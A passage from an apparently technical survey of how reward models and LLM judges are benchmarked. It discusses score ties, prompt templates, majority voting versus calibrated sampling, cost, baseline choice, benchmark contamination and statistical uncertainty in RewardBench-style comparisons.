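Malik and colleagues found that chat models tended to give several of the four answers the same rating. A finer scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the comparisons between two answers to the same prompt ended in a tie, compared with 16% in the reference scores that came with the data. With ties broken at random, GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 32% of the time, not much better than guessing.

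One reason is that about 74% of the variation in ratings was between prompts and only 26% was between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 rated all the answers high on some prompts and low on others, which left little of the rating scale for separating four similar answers.

GPT-5 could often tell the answers apart when Landesberg asked it to compare them directly. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 60% with separate ratings to 4% with direct comparison. Accuracy rose from 61% to 81%, counting each tie as half right. On the 3,662 of these pairs that GPT-5 had rated equally although the reference scores differed, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time.

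A rough calculation shows how much ties could lower a judge's score on a four-way test. Suppose a judge rates the right answer highest on 50 of 100 prompts, ties it for highest with one wrong answer on 30, and gets the other 20 wrong. With half credit for each tie, it scores 65. If it instead picked the right answer in 78.5% of the ties, it would score about 74. A scalar reward model's scores have many decimal places, so they almost never tie.

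Direct comparison isn't always better than separate ratings. When Landesberg compared every pair among four answers and accounted for the tokens used, direct comparison did worse, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. Chat models also differ widely in how useful their separate ratings are. On a shared set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's ratings captured 69% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, while Llama-3.3-70B's captured 19%.

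Another way to get finer scores is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose a model gives one answer an 8 with 60% probability and a 9 with 40%, and gives another answer an 8 with 90% probability and a 7 with 10%. The most likely rating is 8 for both answers, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.9. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that averaging consistently did better than taking the most likely verdict. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that averaged scores usually did better, and that the best range for the scale changed with the judge and the dataset. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial provider offers.

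### How far the template moves a score

Frick and colleagues tested three chat models on PPE's correctness pairs with two templates, one from Arena-Hard and one from AlpacaEval. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a chat model judges other chat models' answers.

| Chat model | Arena-Hard template | AlpacaEval template |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.63 | 0.59 |

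Five small reward models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on the same pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than all five with the first template but lower than all five with the second.

The Arena-Hard template instructs the judge to answer the user's question before comparing the two answers. An official AlpacaEval prompt, reproduced in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), requires a ranking in a fixed format and no other text. If Frick and colleagues used this version or a similar one, the judge could not write out a solution first. Claude's results by subject fit that explanation. The Arena-Hard template raised its accuracy from 0.63 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.81 on general knowledge, but only from 0.52 to 0.54 on code and from 0.57 to 0.58 on following instructions.

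On PPE's human votes, where there is often no solution to work out, the template mattered less and neither template was consistently better. The Arena-Hard template raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 3.7 points and Claude's by 2.0, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's by 2.0 and Llama-3.1-70B's by 1.0. Using one template for every chat model will therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

Templates also partly explain why published comparisons give GPT-4o different scores on JudgeBench (50.9, 56.6 and 59.8). Tan and colleagues obtained the first two on the 350 pairs written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o got 178 pairs right (50.9%) with a plain prompt that asks only for a verdict, and 198 (56.6%) with the Arena-Hard template.

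The third figure can't be a share of 350 pairs, because 209 correct pairs would give 59.7% and 210 would give 60.0%. It does match the unweighted average of GPT-4o's scores on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding with the Arena-Hard template:

(50.65 + 54.08 + 75.00 + 59.52) / 4 = 59.8

The scores of 56.6 and 59.8 most likely come from the same verdicts. The higher score gives the 42 coding pairs as much total weight as the 154 knowledge pairs.

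### Reasoning and repeated sampling

The PPE and JudgeBench results suggest that a judge does better on questions with a checkable answer if it reasons before giving a verdict. The effect on ratings is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning first often doesn't help when the score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities. Once the model has argued for an 8, it gives almost all of the probability to 8, so averaging adds little information. Dadkhahi and colleagues saw the same pattern in their judges and concluded that the useful variation is between separate attempts.

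An evaluator can collect that variation by asking the same question several times and taking a majority vote. If each verdict were right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, a majority of three would be right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

In practice, a model's verdicts on the same proof are not independent. A model that misunderstands a proof once is likely to misunderstand it again, and adding more votes does not correct an error that appears in most of them. A majority vote also gives the same result whether the split is 5–4 or 9–0.

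Dadkhahi and colleagues developed a method that uses the full count. They sample several verdicts, half of them in each order, and count a votes for the first answer, b for the second and t ties, out of n in total. From these they calculate

margin = ½ · log((a + 1) / (b + 1))

tie evidence = log((t + 1) / (n + 1))

The margin is 1.15 for a 9–0 vote and 0.09 for a 5–4 vote. A statistical model that extends Bradley-Terry to allow ties converts the two numbers into probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie. Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted its three parameters on a labeled sample of 5% of the items. The final verdict is the one with the lowest expected error, where confusing a win with a loss counts twice as much as confusing either with a tie.

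They tested the method on pairs drawn from RewardBench 2. In about half of these pairs, and more in the Ties domain, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the correct verdict was "tie". The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in percent with 4 and 12 samples. The last column shows the accuracy a judge would get by always answering "tie", calculated from the published label counts.

| Domain | Majority vote, 4 | Majority vote, 12 | Calibrated, 4 | Calibrated, 12 | Always "tie" |
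|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 45.0 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 56.6 | 53.3 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 55.6 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 60.5 | 50.0 |
| Math | 65.8 | 63.5 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 49.8 |
| Safety | 65.0 | 63.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 | 49.8 |
| Focus | 62.9 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 72.5 | 49.5 |
| Ties | 84.4 | 84.2 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 71.6 |

Majority voting got slightly worse in every domain as the number of samples rose from 4 to 12. On Factuality, 53% of the pairs were ties, but majority voting produced a tie in only about 6% of cases, and extra votes did not correct this. The calibrated method improved with more samples, though in most domains the gains levelled off at around 12.

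Part of the improvement comes from learning how common ties are. On Factuality with four samples, the calibrated method barely beats a judge that always answers "tie". The gains on Math, Safety and Focus are more convincing, but they don't carry over directly to the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, where five of the six domains have exactly one right answer per prompt. The method also needs labeled examples from the test domain, which the standard protocol doesn't give chat models.

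### Speed and cost

A scalar reward model is fast because it writes no text. A judge writes its reply one token at a time, and a reasoning model may write a long argument before its verdict. Malik and colleagues report that a full run of RewardBench 2, mainly on Nvidia H100 chips, takes about 8 minutes for an average reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion. The benchmark has 7,052 answers without the Ties domain, so the smaller model scores roughly 15 answers a second or more.

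The number of calls to a chat model depends on the protocol. Scoring those 7,052 answers takes 1,763 calls if the model ranks four at a time and 7,052 if it rates them separately. Comparing every pair in both orders would take 12 calls per prompt, or 21,156 in total. Sampling each verdict 12 times would multiply any of these figures by 12.

Xu and colleagues timed both types of model on the 2,985 pairs of the original RewardBench. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model took 107 seconds on four Nvidia A100 chips. Sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model hosted remotely, brought the total to 1,113 seconds, about ten times as long. Most of the extra time came from the hosting service, which handled 200 requests per minute and so needed at least 15 minutes. The ratio therefore depends on how much capacity a developer can rent as well as on the model.

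A 20-minute wait hardly matters for a benchmark, but it is a serious obstacle in training because the policy can't learn from its answers until they have scores. One of Xu and colleagues' training runs involved about 117,000 pairs, even with only four answers per prompt. Judging all the pairs with DeepSeek-R1 at 200 requests per minute would have taken almost ten hours.

### Calling the slow judge only when needed

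Xu and colleagues let the small reward model handle most pairs and sent only the doubtful ones to DeepSeek-R1. Doubtful pairs are hard to recognise. A small gap between two scores is a poor signal, because it may only mean that people would disagree about the answers, in which case a stronger judge can't help much. A stronger judge is more useful when the pair is unlike anything in the small model's training data.

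The reward model therefore has a final layer that estimates how far a new pair of answers lies from the training examples, as represented inside the model. This uncertainty score starts at 1 and rises with that distance. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two answers and returns a win, a loss or a tie. The system converts a win or loss into a large score difference and a tie into a difference of zero, so that the training algorithm can use these verdicts together with the reward model's own scores.

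The extra layer hardly changed the reward model's own accuracy, and choosing pairs by uncertainty worked better than choosing the same number at random.

| Benchmark | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 |
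| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 86% of the improvement from sending every pair. On RM-Bench, sending a similar share achieved 69%. Sending fewer pairs reduced time by less than it reduced calls, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, the most uncertain 42.5% took 609 seconds, compared with 541 for the same number of random pairs.

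The system also helped modestly in training. A policy trained with the small reward model alone won 28.1% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard. The win rate was 29.8% when the system sent 18% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1, and 28.5% when a similar number were chosen at random.

CAMEL and Fast-Slow Thinking RM also use slower reasoning only when a fast score is uncertain. The slower judge can be wrong too, so a developer may want to know when to doubt its verdict. Repeated sampling can estimate the judge's uncertainty but takes several times as much computation. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a simple linear function to estimate it from a reasoning judge's internal states, with about a tenth of the computing power. This requires access to those internal states, so it doesn't work for chat models available only through a commercial interface.

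## Which models serve as baselines, and how independent are they of the test?

A reward model's benchmark score means little without the scores of other systems, called baselines, on the same items. Baselines range from random guessing to a panel of experts, and beating each one supports a different conclusion.

| Baseline | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|
| Random choice | The reward model has learned something relevant to the test |
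| A rule that picks the longer answer | It does more than reward length |
| Open scalar reward model | It has better training data, a better method or a better starting model |
| Implicit reward model | Training a separate reward model was worth the effort |
| Open chat model | Special training helped, if both models had the same starting point |
| Trained judge | A scalar model can reach this accuracy without written reasoning |
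| Commercial chat model | It could replace a paid service on this kind of task |
| Human raters | It matches the benchmark's labels more often than another person would |

### Simple rules

Simple rules take almost no computation and can show that a result is weaker than it looks. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that chooses between answers by comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text. On HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up information, the model was right 58.1% of the time, significantly more often than a coin flip. But it had given the same reply to every item, and that reply was correct for 58.1% of them.

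Nandakishore also scored a rule that always picks the longer answer. It got 44.1% on RewardBench, 46.8% on RM-Bench and 46.7% on JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%, and 22.3% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. The right answer in these benchmarks is therefore slightly more often the shorter one, which makes this rule easy to beat. Always picking the shorter answer would be a harder baseline, scoring about 56% on RewardBench. In *LegalRewardBench* the right answers are on average a third longer than the wrong ones, so favoring long answers may help there.

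### Open models

Open scalar models such as ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward, INF-ORM and Nvidia's Nemotron are convenient baselines because anyone can download them and run them on the same items. The comparison is most informative when the new model differs from the baseline in only one way. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes a reward model that produces a spread of possible scores for each answer. One version, which used the same training data and underlying language model as ArmoRM, averaged 66.2 across six tests, compared with ArmoRM's 62.3. This is good evidence for the new scoring method. But Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size, averaged 76.9, so the new model is not a leading one.

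A larger open model can be a weaker baseline. INF-ORM, with 70 billion parameters, scores 76.5 on RewardBench 2, almost eight points below the best 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

Beating a DPO model is now a modest achievement, but such implicit reward models were stronger baselines when reward-model benchmarks were new. In *RewardBench* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's post announcing the benchmark, three of the top five models were chat models trained with DPO. Specialised models soon overtook them. In the later table by Lambert and colleagues, ArmoRM scores 89.0 and a DPO model with 70 billion parameters scores 76.1. The DPO model did especially badly on the older preference sets, scoring 52.8 against ArmoRM's 74.3.

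An open chat model is most useful as a baseline when the reward model was built from it, because the difference between their scores shows what the training added. A comparison with GPT-4o alone would not show this. On *LegalRewardBench*, the chat model Qwen3-8B scores 75.7 with no special training. A Skywork reward model built on it scores 78.1 and a trained judge built on it scores 78.3, so training added about two and a half points for both. An older Skywork model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores 67.0, slightly less than the 67.4 of the chat model it started from, so its training did not improve its score on legal questions.

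### Human raters

A human score depends on how a benchmark's designers chose the items, so it may not be a natural ceiling. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people score above 90% on its benchmark, which tests judgements about images as well as text. The designers kept pairs on which experts strongly agreed, so other people should do well on them too.

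On *LegalRewardBench*, by contrast, people agreed with one another on only about 80% of a small sample of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.7 matched the labels 86.9% of the time. The labels came from automatic scoring that a human annotator had confirmed. A model may match such labels more reliably than a second annotator does, so Claude's higher figure doesn't show that it judges legal answers better than a lawyer.

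### The case for commercial chat models

Most comparisons include commercial chat models because readers know them, so a score next to GPT-4o's is easier to interpret than one next to INF-ORM's. Chat models also judge answers well without special training, and many developers already use them as judges. A benchmark that includes both chat models and reward models helps a team that needs preference labels decide whether to pay for a chat model's judgments or run a small reward model itself.

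The comparison is less useful for explaining why one model is better. Providers don't publish the size or training data of most commercial models. If a small reward model outscores one of them, the cause could be its data, its method or its being built for this task. *Diffusion Reward Models* prints the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in gray, with a note that such models are not directly comparable in size or reported training data.

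Reproducing the scores is also difficult. Lambert and colleagues put commercial models on the RewardBench leaderboard but left them out of the paper "because they are not reproducible". Malik and colleagues, who include five of the same researchers, later put commercial models in the main table of RewardBench 2. Some entries give a dated version, such as claude-opus-4-20250514. Others, such as gemini-2.5-pro, have no date, and a provider can change the model behind such a name. Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can run even a dated version.

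The exact model version does not fully describe a baseline. The table of judges in *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, lists three additional reasoning settings for GPT-5.5, and each is in effect a different baseline. The service that hosts a model can also affect its score. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) counted failed requests as errors, and 174 of the 5,172 replies from a hosted version of Qwen3.6 were unusable, partly because of limits on the number of requests.

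Open weights avoid much of this trouble. When Li and colleagues couldn't get two other Qwen models from their hosting company, they ran the published weights on their own hardware. For commercial models, the best substitute is to publish every individual verdict, as Nandakishore did for all the judges in the study. Others can then check the totals and reanalyse the errors, although they can't get the same model's verdict on a new item.

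### How old baselines mislead

Many papers compare new reward models with chat models that are two years old. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) reports a RewardBench score of 93.6 for its 8-billion-parameter model. The commercial baselines are Gemini 1.5 at 86.8 and GPT-4o at 86.7, with both scores copied from a 2024 paper. Duan and colleagues had access to newer models, since they used GPT-4.1 to judge the policies they trained and GPT-5 to interpret their reward model's internal features.

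The seven-point lead over GPT-4o is also a poor measure of their method, because they started from a Skywork model that already scored 93.1 and improved it by half a point. That Skywork model is the relevant baseline, and their table includes it.

*Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, still uses GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its only commercial baselines. Its main model scores 65.6 on RewardBench 2, just above GPT-4o's 64.9. The model would have been 14 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Malik and colleagues had tested in 2025.

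Li and colleagues paid about $12 per 1,000 judgements for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. At that rate, one pass through all 2,985 RewardBench pairs would cost about $36, so cost can't be the main reason for copying old scores. Copying has the advantage that every paper uses the same number, but that number describes a model few people would now choose as a judge.

On Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 59%, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 66% and 75%, and Gemini 3 Pro between 75% and 80%. Developers of a new reward model that scored 65% could truthfully say it beats GPT-4o, which Hu and colleagues call "widely used", even though it would trail Gemini 3 Pro by at least ten points and people by more than 25. *OSReward* ranks 27 chat models by how accurately they judge whether a computer-use agent completed its task. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first and GPT-5.5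 second, while GPT-4o ranks below even GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a reward model appears better or worse than chat models. On *LegalRewardBench*, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 78.1, above GPT-4o (74.6) but below GPT-5.2 (80.5), GPT-5.5 (83.7) and Claude Opus 4.7 (86.9).

Li and colleagues' September 2026 study appears to have the newest published scores for commercial chat models on the general-purpose benchmarks. It used 1,500 pairs from RewardBench and all 350 GPT-4o pairs from JudgeBench. Judges saw each pair once, in random order, and returned a verdict with probabilities but no explanation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

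| Model | RewardBench sample | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9 | 71.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 94.0 | 71.1 |

An old baseline is much more misleading on some tests than on others. GPT-6 Astra is less than two points more accurate than GPT-4.1 on RewardBench, where there was little room for improvement, but 21 points more accurate on JudgeBench. The Skywork model is level with GPT-4.1 on JudgeBench, so a paper with GPT-4.1 as its newest baseline would report a tie, even though the Skywork model is 22 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

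These are not official leaderboard results. The RewardBench sample doesn't follow the benchmark's weighting, and the reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran at low effort, so higher settings might raise their scores. Li and colleagues also tried 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, on which Skywork scored 79% and GPT-6 Astra 75%. Each score has a standard error of about four points, so the sample is too small to show which model is better.

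### When chat models write the answers

Chat models often help to build the benchmarks that later test them. In RewardBench 2, GPT-4o wrote candidate answers for five of the six domains and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three. Chat-model judges tend to prefer text from their own model family, and Malik and colleagues found a slight preference of the same kind in scalar reward models. This preference can raise or lower a judge's score, depending on whether its family wrote the right answer or a wrong one, so the direction of the bias is unknown without a count of the right and wrong answers each model wrote. Malik and colleagues tried to limit the bias by using many different models. It should matter least in Precise Instruction Following, where one model wrote all four answers to each prompt.

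The likely direction of any bias is clearer for *LegalRewardBench*. About 30 models wrote its answers. Strong commercial models wrote a larger share of the right answers, while mid-sized models appear more often among the wrong ones. A judge that prefers the style of commercial models would therefore score higher. If commercial judges have that preference, the comparison gives them an advantage over small reward models.

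JudgeBench's main set, by contrast, puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o has to spot its own mistakes.

### When chat models choose the items

For RewardBench 2's Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues kept only the items on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed. This should favor both models, because it removes many items they would have got wrong. If Claude had answered the benchmark's questions exactly as it answered the questions used for filtering, it would have scored 100% on Factuality.

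Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.3%, below Claude Opus 4 (82.7%) and the leading Skywork model (84.6%). The filtering task was to pick the most accurate answer, while the benchmark task is to pick the best answer or rate each answer separately. This change of task may explain much of the drop. Whatever the cause, the model gained far less from the filter than its role suggests. It might still have scored lower without the filter, but checking this would require its results on the discarded items.

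The filter can also penalise a model that is more factually accurate than GPT-4o and Claude. Where both made the same factual mistake, the item stayed in with a wrong label, so a judge that gets the fact right is marked wrong. This would hurt newer chat models most and help a reward model that had learned GPT-4o's mistakes from its training data.

The effects of other filters are harder to predict. Hu and colleagues used an ensemble of judges to select pairs for Multimodal RewardBench 2. Such a filter raises the judges' own scores if it drops pairs they get wrong, and lowers those scores if it drops pairs they all judge correctly.

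For questions in *LegalRewardBench* that had no automatic check, a commercial model scored the answers using criteria written by legal annotators. People then reviewed the resulting pairs and kept only those where they agreed with the model's ranking. This review could remove the model's mistakes but not add pairs it had missed. The process probably favors the scoring model and related models, though the written criteria should reduce this effect by leaving less to the model's judgment.

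### When chat models label the data

A chat model can also supply the preference labels used to train a reward model. The Tulu preference mix, which Malik and colleagues used to train many of their reward models, contains about 270,000 pairwise judgements by GPT-4o. One version of the model in *Diffusion Reward Models* learned from the same collection. It averages 65.8 across the six tests, against 67.7 for GPT-4o, so this partly compares a model with the source of its training labels. The two are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and the benchmark can't reveal mistakes that its own labels share.

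Malik and colleagues' results allow a rough check for this. They trained reward models from five starting models on either the Tulu mix or the Skywork mix, a smaller collection drawn from existing preference datasets. On Factuality, where GPT-4o helped set the labels, the Tulu versions scored 8 to 13 points higher than the Skywork versions, as one would expect if the Tulu versions had learned to agree with GPT-4o.

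But GPT-4o also helped label the Safety items, on which the Tulu versions scored 5 to 9 points lower. People checked every Safety item, which may have removed GPT-4o's influence. The Tulu mix may also contain more examples in which the facts matter. The Factuality result is therefore suggestive at most.

In the table from *Diffusion Reward Models*, GPT-4o has its largest lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.2 points, on RMB, whose labels came from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-4o has its largest deficit, 5.0 points, on JudgeBench, where it wrote both answers to every question. On the other four tests, the difference ranges from 0.4 points in GPT-4o's favor to 2.1 in Claude's. The RMB and JudgeBench gaps are both in the direction one would predict from OpenAI models' roles in creating those tests. With only two models, though, the pattern could be a coincidence, and Claude may just be better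 at difficult reasoning.

### When chat models judge the trained policy

Chat models often also judge the policies trained with a reward model. Duan and colleagues used their reward model to train a policy, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of the original model. The trained policy won 50% of the comparisons and lost 22%. If a reward model had been trained on an OpenAI model's labels, an OpenAI judge might favor the resulting policy because the judge and the labeling model have similar biases.

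Duan and colleagues reduced this worry by also asking two human experts to compare 50 pairs of answers. The experts preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases, about as often as GPT-4.1 did, and the original model in 31%, more often than GPT-4.1 did. Fifty pairs are too few to tell whether GPT-4.1 was biased, but the experts' judgments, which don't depend on any chat model's preferences, support the claim that training improved the policy.

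## Where do small reward models beat frontier chat models, and where do they lose?

The best-known win for a small reward model is on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, tops the table that Malik and colleagues published. It scores 84.1, compared with 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5 for Claude Opus 4. Its lead varies widely across the benchmark's six domains.

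| Domain | Skywork 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | Lead over Gemini | Lead over Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 | +9.1 | +1.9 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 | +4.4 | +24.4 |
| Math | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 | −12.2 | +2.7 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 | +8.6 | +7.2 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 | +17.9 | +12.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 | +0.1 | −2.5 |
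| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 | +4.6 | +7.6 |

Each domain contributes one sixth of its own gap to the overall lead. Focus contributes 3.0 points of the 4.6-point lead over Gemini, Factuality 1.5, Safety 1.4 and Precise Instruction Following 0.7, while Math subtracts 2.0. More than half of the lead over Claude, 4.1 of 7.6 points, comes from Precise Instruction Following, where Claude did badly.

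The size of the lead also depends on the weighting. The Skywork model would be 2.0 points ahead of Gemini without Focus, and 8.3 points ahead if every prompt counted equally. A developer who needed a judge only for mathematics would choose Gemini.

The two kinds of model differ more on Focus than on any other domain. Of the 17 specialized reward models in the table, 16 score above 90 on it, compared with only one of the four chat models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Math, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat every specialized model, but the two Claude models score about 75, slightly below the leading Skywork model.

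Only one of the eight small models in the table beats Gemini 2.5 Pro. Skywork's other 8-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen3 instead of Llama, scores 78.4.

### How certain is the lead?

A benchmark contains only a sample of the prompts it could have used, so some of any gap may be luck. The standard error estimates how much a gap would typically vary from one sample of prompts to another. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n prompts, and we treat their results as independent,

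standard error of the gap = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For Precise Instruction Following, p₁ is 0.663, p₂ is 0.619 and n is 160:

√( 0.00140 + 0.00147 ) = 0.054

The gap of 4.4 points is smaller than its standard error of 5.4 points. As a rule of thumb, a gap of less than two standard errors could easily be chance. The same calculation gives much firmer results for most of the other domains.

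| Domain | Prompts | Skywork's lead over Gemini | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | +9.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | +4.4 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Math | 183 | −12.2 | 3.8 | −3.2 |
| Safety | 450 | +8.6 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| Focus | 495 | +17.9 | 1.9 | 9.6 |
| Ties | 102 | +0.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | 1,865 | +4.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The standard error of the average is the square root of the sum of the six squared domain errors, divided by six. It is approximate because the Ties score is not a simple share of correct answers. Still, a lead of three standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts the benchmark contains.

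A paired comparison would be more informative. Both models answered the same prompts, and some prompts are hard for everyone. Prompts that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. What matters is b, the number that only the first model gets right, and c, the number that only the second gets right:

standard error of the gap = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

On the 160 instruction-following prompts, the published percentages correspond to 106 correct answers for Skywork and 99 for Gemini, a lead of 4.4 points. If the models' errors were unrelated, Skywork alone would be right on about 41 prompts and Gemini alone on about 34, which gives the same standard error as before, 5.4 points. If the models mostly failed on the same prompts, those counts might be 17 and 10. The standard error would then be 3.2 points, and Skywork's lead would be somewhat more convincing. Determining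 which case applies requires both models' verdicts on every prompt, not just their totals.

Neither formula accounts for selection. When a developer trains many reward models and reports the best, that model's score partly reflects luck. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models of their own and listed the top scorer for each combination of starting model and data. For one combination, nine different training settings gave scores from 49.8 to 63.5, and the summary table shows the 63.5.

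Most of that spread is probably real, since training settings affect quality. But if ten equally good models each had an independent standard error of one point, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. With 100 models, it would be about 2.5 points too high. The actual inflation is usually smaller because all the models are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are partly correlated.

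The leading Skywork model may have avoided much of this problem. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that they chose between versions of their reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs their own annotators had checked. Choosing on separate data doesn't inflate a benchmark score. But the top score in a table of many models still reflects some selection effect.

### Most small models lose to GPT-4o

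Liu and colleagues compared the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on seven tests, counting the two parts of PPE separately. The table shows three of the models built on Qwen3. The last column shows how typical their results are. For six of the tests, it gives the number of reward models that beat GPT-4o, out of 13 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, based on the scores in *Diffusion Reward Models*.

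| Test | Skywork 0.6B | Skywork 1.7B | Skywork 8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Small models above GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.7 | 86.7 | 84.2 | – |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 78.2 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 8 of 13 |
| JudgeBench | 67.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 7 of 13 |
| RMB | 74.5 | 78.1 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 70.6 | 3 of 13 |
| PPE, human votes | 65.3 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 1 of 13 |
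| PPE, correctness | 68.3 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 1 of 13 |
| RM-Bench | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 1 of 13 |

Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model averages 70.9 over the seven tests, about the same as GPT-4o (70.4) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (70.8). But this series is unusual. Of the 13 small models, only Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4o on PPE or RM-Bench, and the other 12 all average lower than GPT-4o over the six tests.

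Small reward models beat GPT-4o most often on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. JudgeBench is weak evidence of a general advantage, because GPT-4o is judging its own answers there. Many small reward models outscore frontier chat models on one or two tests, but only a few do so across many tests.

### Predicting people's votes

When Frick and colleagues released PPE in 2024, chat models were better than small reward models at predicting which answer Chatbot Arena visitors would prefer. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of the votes, while Athene-RM-8B, the best model with 8 billion parameters or fewer, agreed with 64.6%. With about 16,000 votes, the gap between two models has a standard error of only about half a point, so this 3.1-point lead is well established.

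Accuracy on these votes falls in a narrow range. Always picking the longer answer gets 59.8%, only eight points below GPT-4o. The table breaks the results down by prompt type. Both chat models used the Arena-Hard template.

| Votes | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Athene-RM-8B | Always the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.7 | 67.3 | 64.6 | 59.8 |
| Hard prompts | 68.5 | 69.3 | 64.4 | 59.7 |
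| Easy prompts | 68.5 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 59.2 |
| Instruction following | 67.5 | 68.4 | 64.8 | 57.1 |
| Code | 67.7 | 68.1 | 65.2 | 61.4 |
| Math | 72.6 | 71.8 | 62.9 | 57.5 |
| Shorter answer won | 52.7 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 6.1 |

GPT-4o leads by almost ten points on mathematics, compared with two to four points on the other types of prompt. People presumably tend to vote for the right solution, so a judge that can work out the solution has an advantage. GPT-4o's lead on code is much smaller, at 2.4 points.

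The last row covers votes in which people preferred the shorter answer. Both chat models do little better than guessing on these votes, and several small reward models do slightly better than the chat models. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, gets 56.8%. But small models are not generally better at this, because several with 7 billion parameters score between 38% and 46%.

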